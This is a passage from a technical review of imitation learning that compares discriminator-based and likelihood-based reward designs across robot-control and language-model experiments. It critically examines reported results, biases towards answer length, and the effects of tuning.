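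Orsini and colleagues drew every setting at random. They first tried about 12,000 combinations per task and dropped the options that clearly did badly. Most of their conclusions come from the next round, which had about 25,000 combinations per task. To judge an option such as the logit reward, they reported the 95th percentile of scores among all agents that used it. A user who tries 13 random combinations with that option has about an even chance of getting at least one score that high. Because the other settings also vary, an option can't score best just because it suits one set of defaults.

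Without absorbing states, the reward −ln(1 − D) did best on the five tasks where better behaviour goes with longer episodes, because it is biased towards long episodes. With absorbing states, the logit reward did best on every task with machine-made demonstrations, ln D was only slightly worse, and −ln(1 − D) fell behind on the humanoid and pen tasks.

FAIRL did so badly in the initial round that Orsini and colleagues dropped it. They suspect the cause was its exponential term, which can produce enormous rewards, and capping the rewards helped. Tuning may explain why Ghasemipour and colleagues got better results, since they reported that with enough tuning, either FAIRL or the logit reward could outperform the other.

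Observation normalisation rescales each input, such as the speed of a joint, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It often affected the score much more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and the best way to calculate the mean and standard deviation also varied. If two published methods differ in both reward and normalisation, the normalisation could easily account for the difference in their scores.

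**Regularisation.** An overly accurate discriminator gives the learner little guidance. If D rises from 0.001 to 0.002, for instance, the reward −ln(1 − D) rises by only 0.001. Regularisers prevent the discriminator from fitting its data too closely. Spectral normalisation rescales the network's weights to limit how fast its output can change with its input. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that penalises overly steep changes in the output between demonstrations and learner data. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

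Spectral normalisation did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did only slightly worse and matched the gradient penalty, which is much more common in this field. On the four easiest movement tasks, the discriminator needed no regulariser. However, an unregularised discriminator worked best at a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A test that compares regularisers at one fixed learning rate could therefore exaggerate their benefit.

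The ranking of rewards reversed with human demonstrations, and −ln(1 − D) beat the logit. Showing the discriminator the actions as well as the states usually helped with machine-made demonstrations but hurt with human ones. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation also worked better with human data.

Orsini and colleagues suggest a reason for the reversal. The human operators chose when to stop, so their runs varied in length, whereas the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The learner may therefore have been unable to match the human frequencies exactly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the penalty for such a mismatch, but the reverse KL does not. This explanation fits the results, though the study did not test it separately.

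The table shows final scores in the main round for settings at three points in the ranking. A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Task | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Humanoid | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Door, machine demonstrations | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Door, human demonstrations | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.29 |
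| Hammer, machine demonstrations | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
| Hammer, human demonstrations | 0.46 | 1.15 | 3.04 |

Almost any sensible setting works on Hopper, but on the door task with human demonstrations, a setting at the 99th percentile scored nine times as much as one at the 90th, so luck in tuning could decide a small comparison. Scores far above 1 don't indicate closer imitation. The human door demonstrations earned a true reward of only 796, compared with 2,882 for the machine demonstrations, so a score of 2.29 amounts to a reward of about 1,900. The human operators weren't trying to maximise that reward, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations failed.

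The study compares discriminator methods only with one another, so it can't show whether they are better than cloning, inverse reinforcement learning or rankings. Only two tasks had human data, and both used the same simulated hand. The study draws no general conclusions from these two tasks, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that results with machine-made demonstrations also hold for human ones.

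### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the learner's episodes, including differences that don't matter for the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. GAIL succeeded, but failed when they added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. Since the learner's episodes started with the blocks elsewhere, the discriminator could tell them from the demonstrations whatever the arm did.

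Two checks supported this diagnosis. In the first, Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations and left them out of training. By the end of training, the discriminator gave values close to 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on, but classed the new ones as the learner's. In the second, the learner's training episodes began from the block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the learner's episodes from the demonstrations. A version of GAIL then did much better.

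Spectral normalisation helped only slightly. The discriminator has to locate the red block to judge the lifting, so a general limit on what it can fit doesn't stop it from locating the other blocks. The paper's remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done any of the task. The discriminator can tell the demonstrations from the agent's attempts in these frames only by irrelevant cues, so whenever its accuracy on them reaches 50%, TRAIL reverses the training loss for those frames. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180 out of a possible 200 points, while GAIL with early stopping of episodes scored about 30. Both methods trained on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images, and TRAIL's score fell to about 10 without these alterations.

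TRAIL requires data in which only irrelevant features differ. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead uses demonstrations from several sources and favours features that predict the label consistently across them. Designers can also limit the discriminator's input. PARED does this for language models by using only eight features of each answer.

A discriminator can also learn one relevant cue and miss the rest of the skill. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which players hit a ball with a peg, reports that GAIL trained stably but played poorly. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60% and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 it would get by always outputting 0.5. These results could easily be mistaken for a sign that the learner nearly matched the demonstrator. When the researchers varied the distance between peg and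 ball, the discriminator's logit fell steadily as the distance grew. It had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but staying close is not enough to play well.

The discriminator in that experiment received observations from one moment at a time, so it could not evaluate a sequence of movements. The paper suggests giving it a history of observations. *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, already scores windows of several time steps.

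### Good behaviour labelled as bad

The discriminator's loss counts all of the learner's behaviour as negative examples, even when the learner succeeds. This does little harm early in training, because the learner mostly fails. Later, the discriminator has to separate successful demonstrations from equally successful attempts by the learner. With unlimited data it would converge to D = 0.5, but with a limited set of demonstrations it can keep lowering its loss by memorising their incidental details.

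Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in BabyAI, a grid world where a learner follows written instructions such as "go to a yellow key". They used the true reward to find the learner's successful episodes and removed them from the discriminator's negative examples, but changed nothing else. The table gives success rates in percent with the smallest demonstration sets, which contain about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations depending on the task.

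| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| GAIL without successful negatives | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| Mismatched instructions | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

Removing the successful episodes raised GAIL from 52.3% to 99.5% on the simplest of these tasks. This test only diagnoses the problem, since it relies on the true reward. The practical alternative in the last row pairs each of the learner's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction, which makes the episode a failure for that instruction, and adds a classifier that detects unfinished episodes. This method works only where the learner has many possible goals.

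*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) offers a more general remedy by treating the learner's behaviour as unlabelled instead of bad. The designer assumes that some share of that behaviour, say 70%, is already as good as the demonstrations, and the loss corrects for that share. Orsini and colleagues found that this loss beat the other regularisers on the two tasks with human demonstrations, but not on the other tasks.

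### A reward that keeps changing

The learner's reward changes each time the discriminator updates, and large steps can make the learner cycle between answers. In the example with three answers, A has the highest logit reward. If the learner optimises that reward fully, it will give A every time. An ideal discriminator then gives A a D of 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375 and the other two answers a D of 1, because the learner no longer produces them. The reward for switching to B, the best answer, is now the same as the reward for switching to C, the worst.

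Smaller steps avoid this. Suppose the learner maximises the same logit reward minus a KL penalty, with β = 1 and its current policy as the reference. The best new policy multiplies each of the learner's probabilities by E / L, which turns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the demonstrator's probabilities, in one step. An exact match is less likely in real tasks, where the discriminator is imperfect and actions also change the states that follow, but GAIL limits its policy updates for a similar reason.

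A discriminator's reward can change even when the policy doesn't. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes experiments with adversarial motion priors, a popular discriminator method for making simulated characters move naturally. When the researchers paused the policy's training but kept training the discriminator, its predictions varied widely. They propose replacing the discriminator with an energy-based reward, which avoids training a classifier against the learner.

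Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy gave very little overall gain on most tasks, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The policy usually got worse at once because its first updates relied on an untrained discriminator and an untrained value estimate. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) starts its adversarial stage with a policy from earlier training and protects it with a low learning rate and a cap on the size of each update. Its argument that this preserves the earlier skills assumes that the discriminator is nearly optimal at every step, an assumption that an untrained discriminator doesn't meet.

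Other recent systems stabilise the discriminator itself. ADP adds a gradient penalty and trains the discriminator on stored windows of the learner's past behaviour, so that the negative examples change more slowly. Orsini and colleagues had found that the largest stores worked best. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) also uses a gradient penalty, to stop the discriminator from overfitting to its reference movements. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), adding a regulariser to an existing method's discriminator raised scores on all four movement tasks, for example from 82.5 to 88.0 on Hopper and from 66.8 to 71.4 on Ant. That discriminator helps the method use supplementary demonstrations, so the gains may not carry over to a discriminator that supplies the reward in a GAIL loop.

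Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, give a theoretical reason to regularise both the reward and the policy. Their algorithm penalises large rewards and uses a KL penalty to restrain the policy. They proved that, for fixed penalty strengths, its shortfall from the demonstrator is at most proportional to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations. Doubling K and N therefore halves the bound, whereas a bound that shrank with their square roots would require quadrupling them. The shortfall is measured on the penalised objective, which differs from the true reward.

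In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) worked instead on how D is converted into a reward. They had a language model combine existing conversion formulas into new ones, trained a policy with each candidate, and kept the best as judged by the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations (roughly, how far one set of points must move to match the other). This distance doesn't use the true reward, so someone with only demonstrations and a simulator could run the same search.

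The search used one small arcade game. The winning formula, DAIL, was then tested on two other games and five movement tasks, with ten thinned demonstrations per task and 16 random seeds. It outperformed the three common conversions and FAIRL on both groups of tasks, and also worked with a reinforcement learning algorithm not used in the search. Unlike the logit reward or −ln(1 − D), DAIL need not correspond to any divergence, so the usual proofs that training converges to the demonstrator's behavior don't apply to it.

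## Rewards from the likelihood under a cloned policy

An experimenter can train a cloned policy on the demonstrations once, freeze it, and use the probabilities it gives to the learner's actions as rewards. Unlike a discriminator's rewards, these don't change as the learner changes. The method needs no classifier, and the experimenter has often trained the clone already.

Researchers use "likelihood" for two different rewards. A clone-likelihood reward scores the learner's output by its likelihood under a frozen model of the demonstrator, so it can score answers to prompts that nobody has answered. For a demonstrated-answer reward, the learner is a language model that writes out some reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the demonstrator's answer. This method needs a demonstrated answer for every prompt, but it can train reasoning that no demonstration contains.

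### Raw likelihood and the log-ratio

Suppose the clone in the three-answer example has learned the demonstrator's probabilities exactly. The log-ratio reward for an answer is its log-probability under the clone minus its log-probability under the reference model.

| Answer | Clone | Reference model | Log-likelihood | Log-ratio | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.18 | second |
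| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.20 | 1.10 | best |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.30 | −1.39 | worst |

A learner that maximises raw log-likelihood without an entropy bonus gives A every time and gets a reward of −0.51, whereas the clone would average −0.90. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the best policy is proportional to exp(log-likelihood), which is the clone's own probability, so reinforcement learning reproduces the clone. At β = 0.5, the learner gives A 78% of the time.

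The log-ratio is highest for B. With a KL penalty towards the reference model, β = 1 again reproduces the clone, but β = 0.5 raises B from 30% to 55% and lowers C from 10% to 1.5%. The learner has then moved past the clone, further along the direction from the reference model to the clone.

The log-ratio is highest for the best answer here only because the reference model rarely gave it. If the reference probabilities had been 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the log-ratios would be 1.10, −0.51 and −1.10, and A would score highest. The reward measures how much more often the demonstrator gives an answer than the reference model does. It tracks quality well where the demonstrations corrected a weakness of the reference model, but poorly where the reference model was already better than the demonstrator.

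### Inverting the policy update

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (CSIL), give a justification for the log-ratio that also covers tasks with many steps. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength α:

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect after taking action a in state s, minus later penalties. V(s) is the value of the state, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

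Q(s, a) = α log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

Q(s, a) also equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r(s, a) + γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states. Setting the two expressions equal gives

α log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so the log-ratio of an optimal policy is a shaped version of the reward that the policy optimises. Watson and colleagues substitute the cloned policy for π and obtain a reward for which the clone is optimal, a property they call coherence.

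The derivation needs no separate reward network, but any errors in the cloned policy carry over into the reward. Like other shaped rewards, the log-ratio may also mislead a learner in an environment with different dynamics. Watson and colleagues accept this limitation because recovering the unshaped reward would require demonstrations from a second environment or with a second discount factor, which are hard to get when teaching a single robot a task.

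If the clone is already optimal, further training with the same penalty strength α and the same reference policy improves nothing. CSIL therefore trains the learner with a weaker penalty, β < α. This gives a positive value to states where the clone has a clear preference among actions, while states where the clone matches the reference keep a value of zero, so the learner gains by returning to familiar states.

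Suppose a car can steer left, straight or right, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. On a road from the demonstrations, the clone gives "straight" 0.9 and "left" 0.05, so with α = 1 the log-ratio reward is 0.99 for going straight and −1.90 for turning left. In a field that no demonstrator entered, the clone should match the reference policy, which makes every reward there zero. A car in the field can earn more reward by driving back to the road.

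CSIL uses a uniform reference policy like this one, so its reward is the clone's log-likelihood plus a constant. The constant can't change which action scores highest in a single decision, but over a whole episode it can bias the agent toward prolonging or ending the episode, as −ln(1 − D) and ln D can. Watson and colleagues ran into this problem on robot tasks that end on success. Their rewards were mostly positive, so they had to subtract an upper bound to make every reward negative.

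### Scores far from the demonstrations

The car example assumes that the clone becomes undecided in unfamiliar places, which ordinary neural networks don't reliably do. Watson and colleagues found that when a standard network for continuous actions is used outside its training data, its predictions typically move towards the limits of the action range. Its predicted uncertainty is also unreliable there, because no training example constrained it.

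Overconfidence is especially harmful with continuous actions because the clone outputs a probability density, which has no upper limit. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the reference policy is uniform, with a density of 0.5. If the clone predicts an action with a standard deviation of 0.1, its preferred action has a log-ratio of about 2.1. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01 in a state that no demonstrator visited, the preferred action there has a log-ratio of about 4.4. A learner would get more reward by going to that state and staying there.

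CSIL deals with this by changing the clone's architecture. A wide final layer with a periodic activation function makes the network approximate a stationary Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to a fixed default away from the data. Because the match is imperfect, Watson and colleagues sometimes also refine the reward using the learner's own experience. They also replaced the uniform policy with the clone as the reference in the learner's KL penalty, because learners penalised for departing from the uniform policy diverged.

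Two earlier methods measure how familiar the learner's behaviour is without relying on a single clone's probabilities. Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (DRIL; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) trains several clones on different random samples of the demonstrations and measures how much they disagree about an action. Five clones might give "straight" probabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.92 on a familiar road, a variance of 0.0002. In the field they might give 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.80, a variance of 0.13. DRIL sets a threshold near the top of the variances found on the demonstrations, then gives the learner a reward of +1 below it and −1 above it. The learner also keeps cloning the demonstrations during reinforcement learning.

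Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues introduced Random Expert Distillation (RED) in 2019. It estimates the support of the demonstrations, the region of states and actions they cover. RED uses the same idea as the random network distillation criterion that Hussenot and colleagues tested for choosing settings. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on the demonstrated state-action pairs. The second network's error stays small near those pairs and tends to grow elsewhere. The reward is exp(−σ × squared error), which lies between 0 and 1, and the designer sets the scale σ.

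Both methods detect unfamiliar behaviour better than they rank familiar behaviour. In the example with three answers, the demonstrator gives C 10% of the time. With enough data, all of DRIL's clones assign C a probability of 0.1, so C gets the same +1 as A and B. RED also gives all three answers nearly the same reward, since all three lie within the support. DRIL relies on its cloning loss to learn which familiar action to prefer. Disagreement can also fail to detect unfamiliar behaviour if clones with the same architecture all extrapolate towards the same extreme action.

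### CSIL in simulated control

Watson and colleagues first tested CSIL in small environments with known dynamics, where a table can hold the policy and the network problems don't arise. One environment had a single start, a single goal and a forbidden state. Without disturbances, cloning, GAIL and CSIL all matched the demonstrator's score of 1.237. When random "wind" pushed the agent off course, the demonstrator scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044, GAIL 0.043 and cloning only 0.002. The reward made a difference only once the agent reached states outside the demonstrations, as expected if cloning's errors compound. In a second environment, where episodes could start anywhere, CSIL's advantage over cloning in the wind was much smaller, 0.107 against 0.086, and one IRL method did slightly better than CSIL, with 0.111.

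On the standard simulated movement tasks, CSIL came close to the best of five other methods over ten seeds. Its advantage was larger on tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, where it matched or beat cloning while methods that adjust the reward and the policy against each other struggled. Watson and colleagues also gave two rival methods a cloned starting policy, but both quickly lost the clone's skill because their rewards started from random values. Orsini and colleagues had seen the same with discriminators, so CSIL's advantage probably comes partly from having a meaningful reward from the first step. All scores come from the point in training with the highest true reward.

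CSIL did worse when the learner had to learn from a fixed collection of other behaviour instead of practising. With few demonstrations, no method solved the movement tasks. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between that collection and the demonstrations. A reward that is zero in unfamiliar states gives little guidance when almost no states are familiar.

### Improving a large robot model

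In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot-control model, using an updated version of the algorithm called CSIL++. They fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task and froze it. They then cloned a much smaller policy from the same demonstrations, computed the log-ratio reward from that clone, and improved only the small policy by reinforcement learning. The robot executes the average of the two models' proposed actions.

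They tested it on six simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, with five seeds and 500,000 steps of practice. The table gives median success rates. In the sparse-reward control, the small policy has the same architecture, cloned starting point and stored demonstrations as in CSIL++, but its reward is −1 per step until the task succeeds. ResFit is a published method that learns corrections to a frozen model from a sparse reward.

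| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations | CSIL++ | Sparse-reward control | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | not run | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Coffee | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Mug cleanup | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Threading | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nut assembly | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hammer cleanup | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

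The abstract reports success rates of at least 90% on five of the six tasks, but these medians reach that level on four. CSIL++ never ended below the original model and was the only method whose performance didn't drop early in training on any task. Its largest gain by far was on threading. ResFit's results on that task varied widely between seeds, with a median of zero and an upper quartile of 0.96.

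CSIL++ uses more information than the demonstrations contain. The simulator ends an episode when the task succeeds, and Scherer and colleagues made every reward negative, so the learner gains by succeeding sooner. The sparse-reward control also gets this information, which makes it a useful comparison. But it differs from CSIL++ in both the reward and the KL penalty towards the clone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A control with the sparse reward and the same KL penalty would separate their effects.

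The second column shows whether more demonstrations would have helped more than practice. CSIL++ used fewer than 2,000 episodes of practice on four tasks and slightly more on the other two. Of the five tasks with both results, practice did better than the extra demonstrations on three, tied on one, and did worse on nut assembly, a long task on which CSIL++ barely improved.

On a real robot pushing a cube along a track, CSIL++ became nearly perfect after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice. Training pi-0.5 on 50,000 additional demonstrated steps brought its success rate only to about 50%.

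The quality of the reward depends on what the small policy is trained to do. In another version, the small policy cloned the correction needed to turn pi-0.5's action into the demonstrator's. This version had a median success rate of 0.78 on the coffee task, compared with 0.98 for averaging. The researchers suggest that this clone models the larger network's errors instead of the demonstrated behaviour, and found that its reward separated demonstrations from the robot's own attempts less clearly. They also warn that CSIL++ reinforces flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation.

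### Language models and the length of answers

For a language model, the model before SFT is a natural reference policy. *Self-Rewarding PPO* trains the SFT model further with PPO, using the log-ratio of the SFT model's probabilities to the pretrained model's as the reward. SFT used the 326,000 examples in TULU-v2-mix, and the prompts for reinforcement learning came from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. On Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 for SFT to 32.4. Running SFT for six passes instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, so more training on the same demonstrations did not produce a similar gain.

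With the log-ratio reward, Llama 3 8B's accuracy at following instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%. PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences reached 31.1%, though it made only two passes over the prompts, compared with three for the log-ratio reward. The paper states that the method beat SFT on every benchmark, but in its results, accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 25.7% to 18.3% when the model reasoned before answering.

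The AlpacaEval benchmark reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers, as a raw rate and as a rate corrected for length. The table gives both rates in percent, for models with SFT on TULU alone and for models with further SFT on GPT-4's answers to 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

| Model and SFT data | Raw, SFT | Raw, log-ratio reward | Corrected, SFT | Corrected, log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
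| Mistral, TULU | 4.6 | 13.2 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama, TULU | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Mistral, TULU and UltraFeedback | 16.2 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama, TULU and UltraFeedback | 14.3 | 23.5 | 19.7 | 19.2 |

The raw win rate rises more than the corrected rate every time, and the corrected rate falls slightly in the last two rows. Longer answers probably account for much of the gain in raw win rate.

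The log-ratio tends to encourage longer answers. When the clone writes text, the average log-ratio of its tokens is the KL divergence of the clone from the reference model, which is never negative. A learner that starts from the clone therefore gets more reward, on average, by writing more. Raw log-likelihood has the opposite bias, as described earlier. *Self-Rewarding PPO* reports that answers grew uncontrollably when PPO received the log-ratio token by token, and that giving the sum at the end of the answer solved the problem. The total is the same either way, so the change must have worked by altering how PPO assigns credit to individual tokens, and the incentive to write more remains.

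Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, found that token-by-token rewards could work better. They showed that SFT is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, so the SFT model's log-probabilities already contain a reward for each token. Their reference policy was the same model halfway through SFT. They optimised with REINFORCE, which adds up the rewards directly instead of relying on a learned estimate of future rewards. They used no prompts for reinforcement learning beyond those in the 100,000 SFT demonstrations, which makes the comparison with SFT cleaner than in *Self-Rewarding PPO*.

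The table gives the percentage of answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, that GPT-4o judged better than the SFT model's, counting each tie as half a win.

| Model | Log-ratio, per token | Log-ratio, at the end | Raw log-likelihood, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.2 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 48.1 |

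Removing the reference policy made all four models worse than SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to raw log-likelihood's bias towards short answers, which they say the halfway checkpoint cancels. By the argument above, the checkpoint should instead leave a small bias towards longer answers, since the two models are close but not identical. The paper reports no length correction for its win rates, so part of the gain could still come from longer answers.

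The halfway checkpoint worked best of those tested. An earlier checkpoint made the rewards large and variable, and a later one was so similar to the final model that the differences were mostly noise. In one example, changing a step in a worked overtime calculation from 5 × 1.2 to 5 × 2.2 lowered the reward at the wrong digit and changed it little elsewhere. This is what a designer would want from a per-token reward, but a single example can't establish how often it happens.

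### Scoring the demonstrated answer

A demonstrated-answer reward suits data that contain questions and answers but no reasoning. The learner reads a prompt and writes its reasoning, z. The training program then inserts the demonstrated answer, a*, after the reasoning and computes the probability of a* under the learner. Reasoning that makes a* more probable earns a higher reward. No program or person has to check whether an answer is correct, and the learner doesn't have to write an answer.

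VeriFree (2025) uses the probability of the whole answer as the reward. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It gives the example of a three-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.01 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05 after another, while the other two tokens stay at 0.7 and 0.9.

| Reward | First token at 0.01 | First token at 0.05 |
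|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Average probability | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | −1.69 | −1.15 |

One token, which might only be an unexpected synonym, raises the whole-answer probability fivefold but barely changes the average over tokens. RLPR also subtracts the score the answer gets without any reasoning, so that answers don't earn a reward just for being easy. It skips prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards.

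JEPO, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a group of attempts together. If four pieces of reasoning give the answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average of their logarithms is −1.61. The learner's overall chance of giving the answer is the average probability, 0.3, whose logarithm is −1.20. JEPO uses the logarithm of the average, so one good attempt among several poor ones counts for more.

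These rewards depend on the learner's confidence, which changes during training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn in general terms that rewards become easier to exploit as they rest on less independent evidence. The demonstrated answer is independent evidence, but the probability attached to it comes from the model in training. Raising the log-probability reward therefore reinforces reasoning after which the answer is probable, and also directly raises the probability of the answer given that reasoning. The second effect is ordinary SFT on the answer, with the reasoning as added context.

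### Short answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. All methods except JEPO use the RLOO optimiser, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. Two of the four datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two contain long answers, which are proofs in NuminaMath and responses to general instructions in Alpaca.

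On the mathematics problems, the baseline is a binary reward for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each cell below gives percent accuracy when the model always picks its most probable token, followed by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. It is 1 when the model is certain of the correct answer, and 2 when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

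| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 67.3 | 21.2 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 137.3 | 14.0 / 13.1 |
| SFT on answers | 14.4 / 2.6 | 18.3 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 2.1 |
| Binary reward | 42.7 / 13.9 | 55.9 / 8.3 | 28.6 / 16.9 | 38.3 / 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 5.9 | 31.8 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 15.3 |
| Average probability | 44.0 / 3.0 | 57.4 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 3.7 | 39.2 / 2.3 |
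| Log-probability | 43.3 / 2.2 | 56.8 / 1.6 | 32.4 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 1.8 |

All four rewards reach similar accuracy. These figures average only two training runs, and on Llama with DeepScaleR the reported spread is 1.0 points for log-probability and 1.6 for probability, so the results don't support a ranking of the likelihood rewards. Their small lead over the binary reward also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. The runs in the table used 32 attempts, but with four, the binary reward beat log-probability in three of the four columns.

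SFT looks very weak here, but the setup made the task harder. Kwiatkowski and colleagues discarded the worked solutions and trained the model to give the final answer straight after the question. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning helps on mathematics problems, but not how these rewards would compare with SFT on full solutions.

The rewards differ much more clearly in perplexity. Lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces a log-probability reward by 4.6 but barely changes a probability reward. A model trained with the log-probability reward therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers its perplexity, but it also lowers its accuracy when it samples answers at random instead of picking the most probable token, so which reward looks better depends on how the user will run the model. With sampling, Qwen's accuracy on MATH was 44.2%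 after log-probability training and 55.4% after training with the binary reward.

Yu and colleagues had reported a larger difference between two of these rewards. On Qwen 2.5 7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for VeriFree and 52.6% for a reward that checks answers by rules. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree with its own software, which adds an SFT loss and only uses answers shorter than seven tokens. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the same optimiser and data for both rewards and found almost no difference in accuracy between probability and average probability, so RLPR's lead may come more from its other components.

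*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared a binary reward with a log-probability reward on the same training data. The two also tied on mathematics and science, averaging 31.5% each over seven benchmarks, but log-probability did better on four tests of general knowledge, 36.4% to 34.6%. Piao and Park then added a correction for individual reasoning tokens. It favours a token if the model, with the correct answer in its prompt, assigns that token a higher probability than the reference model does without the answer. This correction is a log-ratio applied to the learner's own words, so the method combines both uses of likelihood. The mathematics and science average rose to 34.0%, but more than half of that gain came from AMC23, a 40-question test where the score rose from 20% to 30%.

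### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

Using the probability of the whole answer as the reward gives the learner no usable signal when answers are long, because the probability is too close to zero. Before training, Llama gave the tokens of the demonstrated proofs an average log-probability of about −1.29, so a 100-token proof would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. If better reasoning raises the average to −1.19, the probability becomes 22,000 times larger but is still practically zero, while the log-probability reward rises by 10.

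The table gives Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results for long answers, with perplexity followed by the average reasoning length in tokens. The five tokens listed for SFT are formatting.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 4.04 / 84 |
| SFT on answers | 3.04 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Average probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
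| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.44 / 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.45 / 17 |

Training with log-probability rewards matched SFT almost exactly because the models stopped reasoning. They wrote so little before the answer that the part of the update that reinforces reasoning had almost no text to act on, and the rest of the update is the same as in SFT. On the mathematics problems, reasoning also got shorter at first under log-probability rewards, but its length then recovered.

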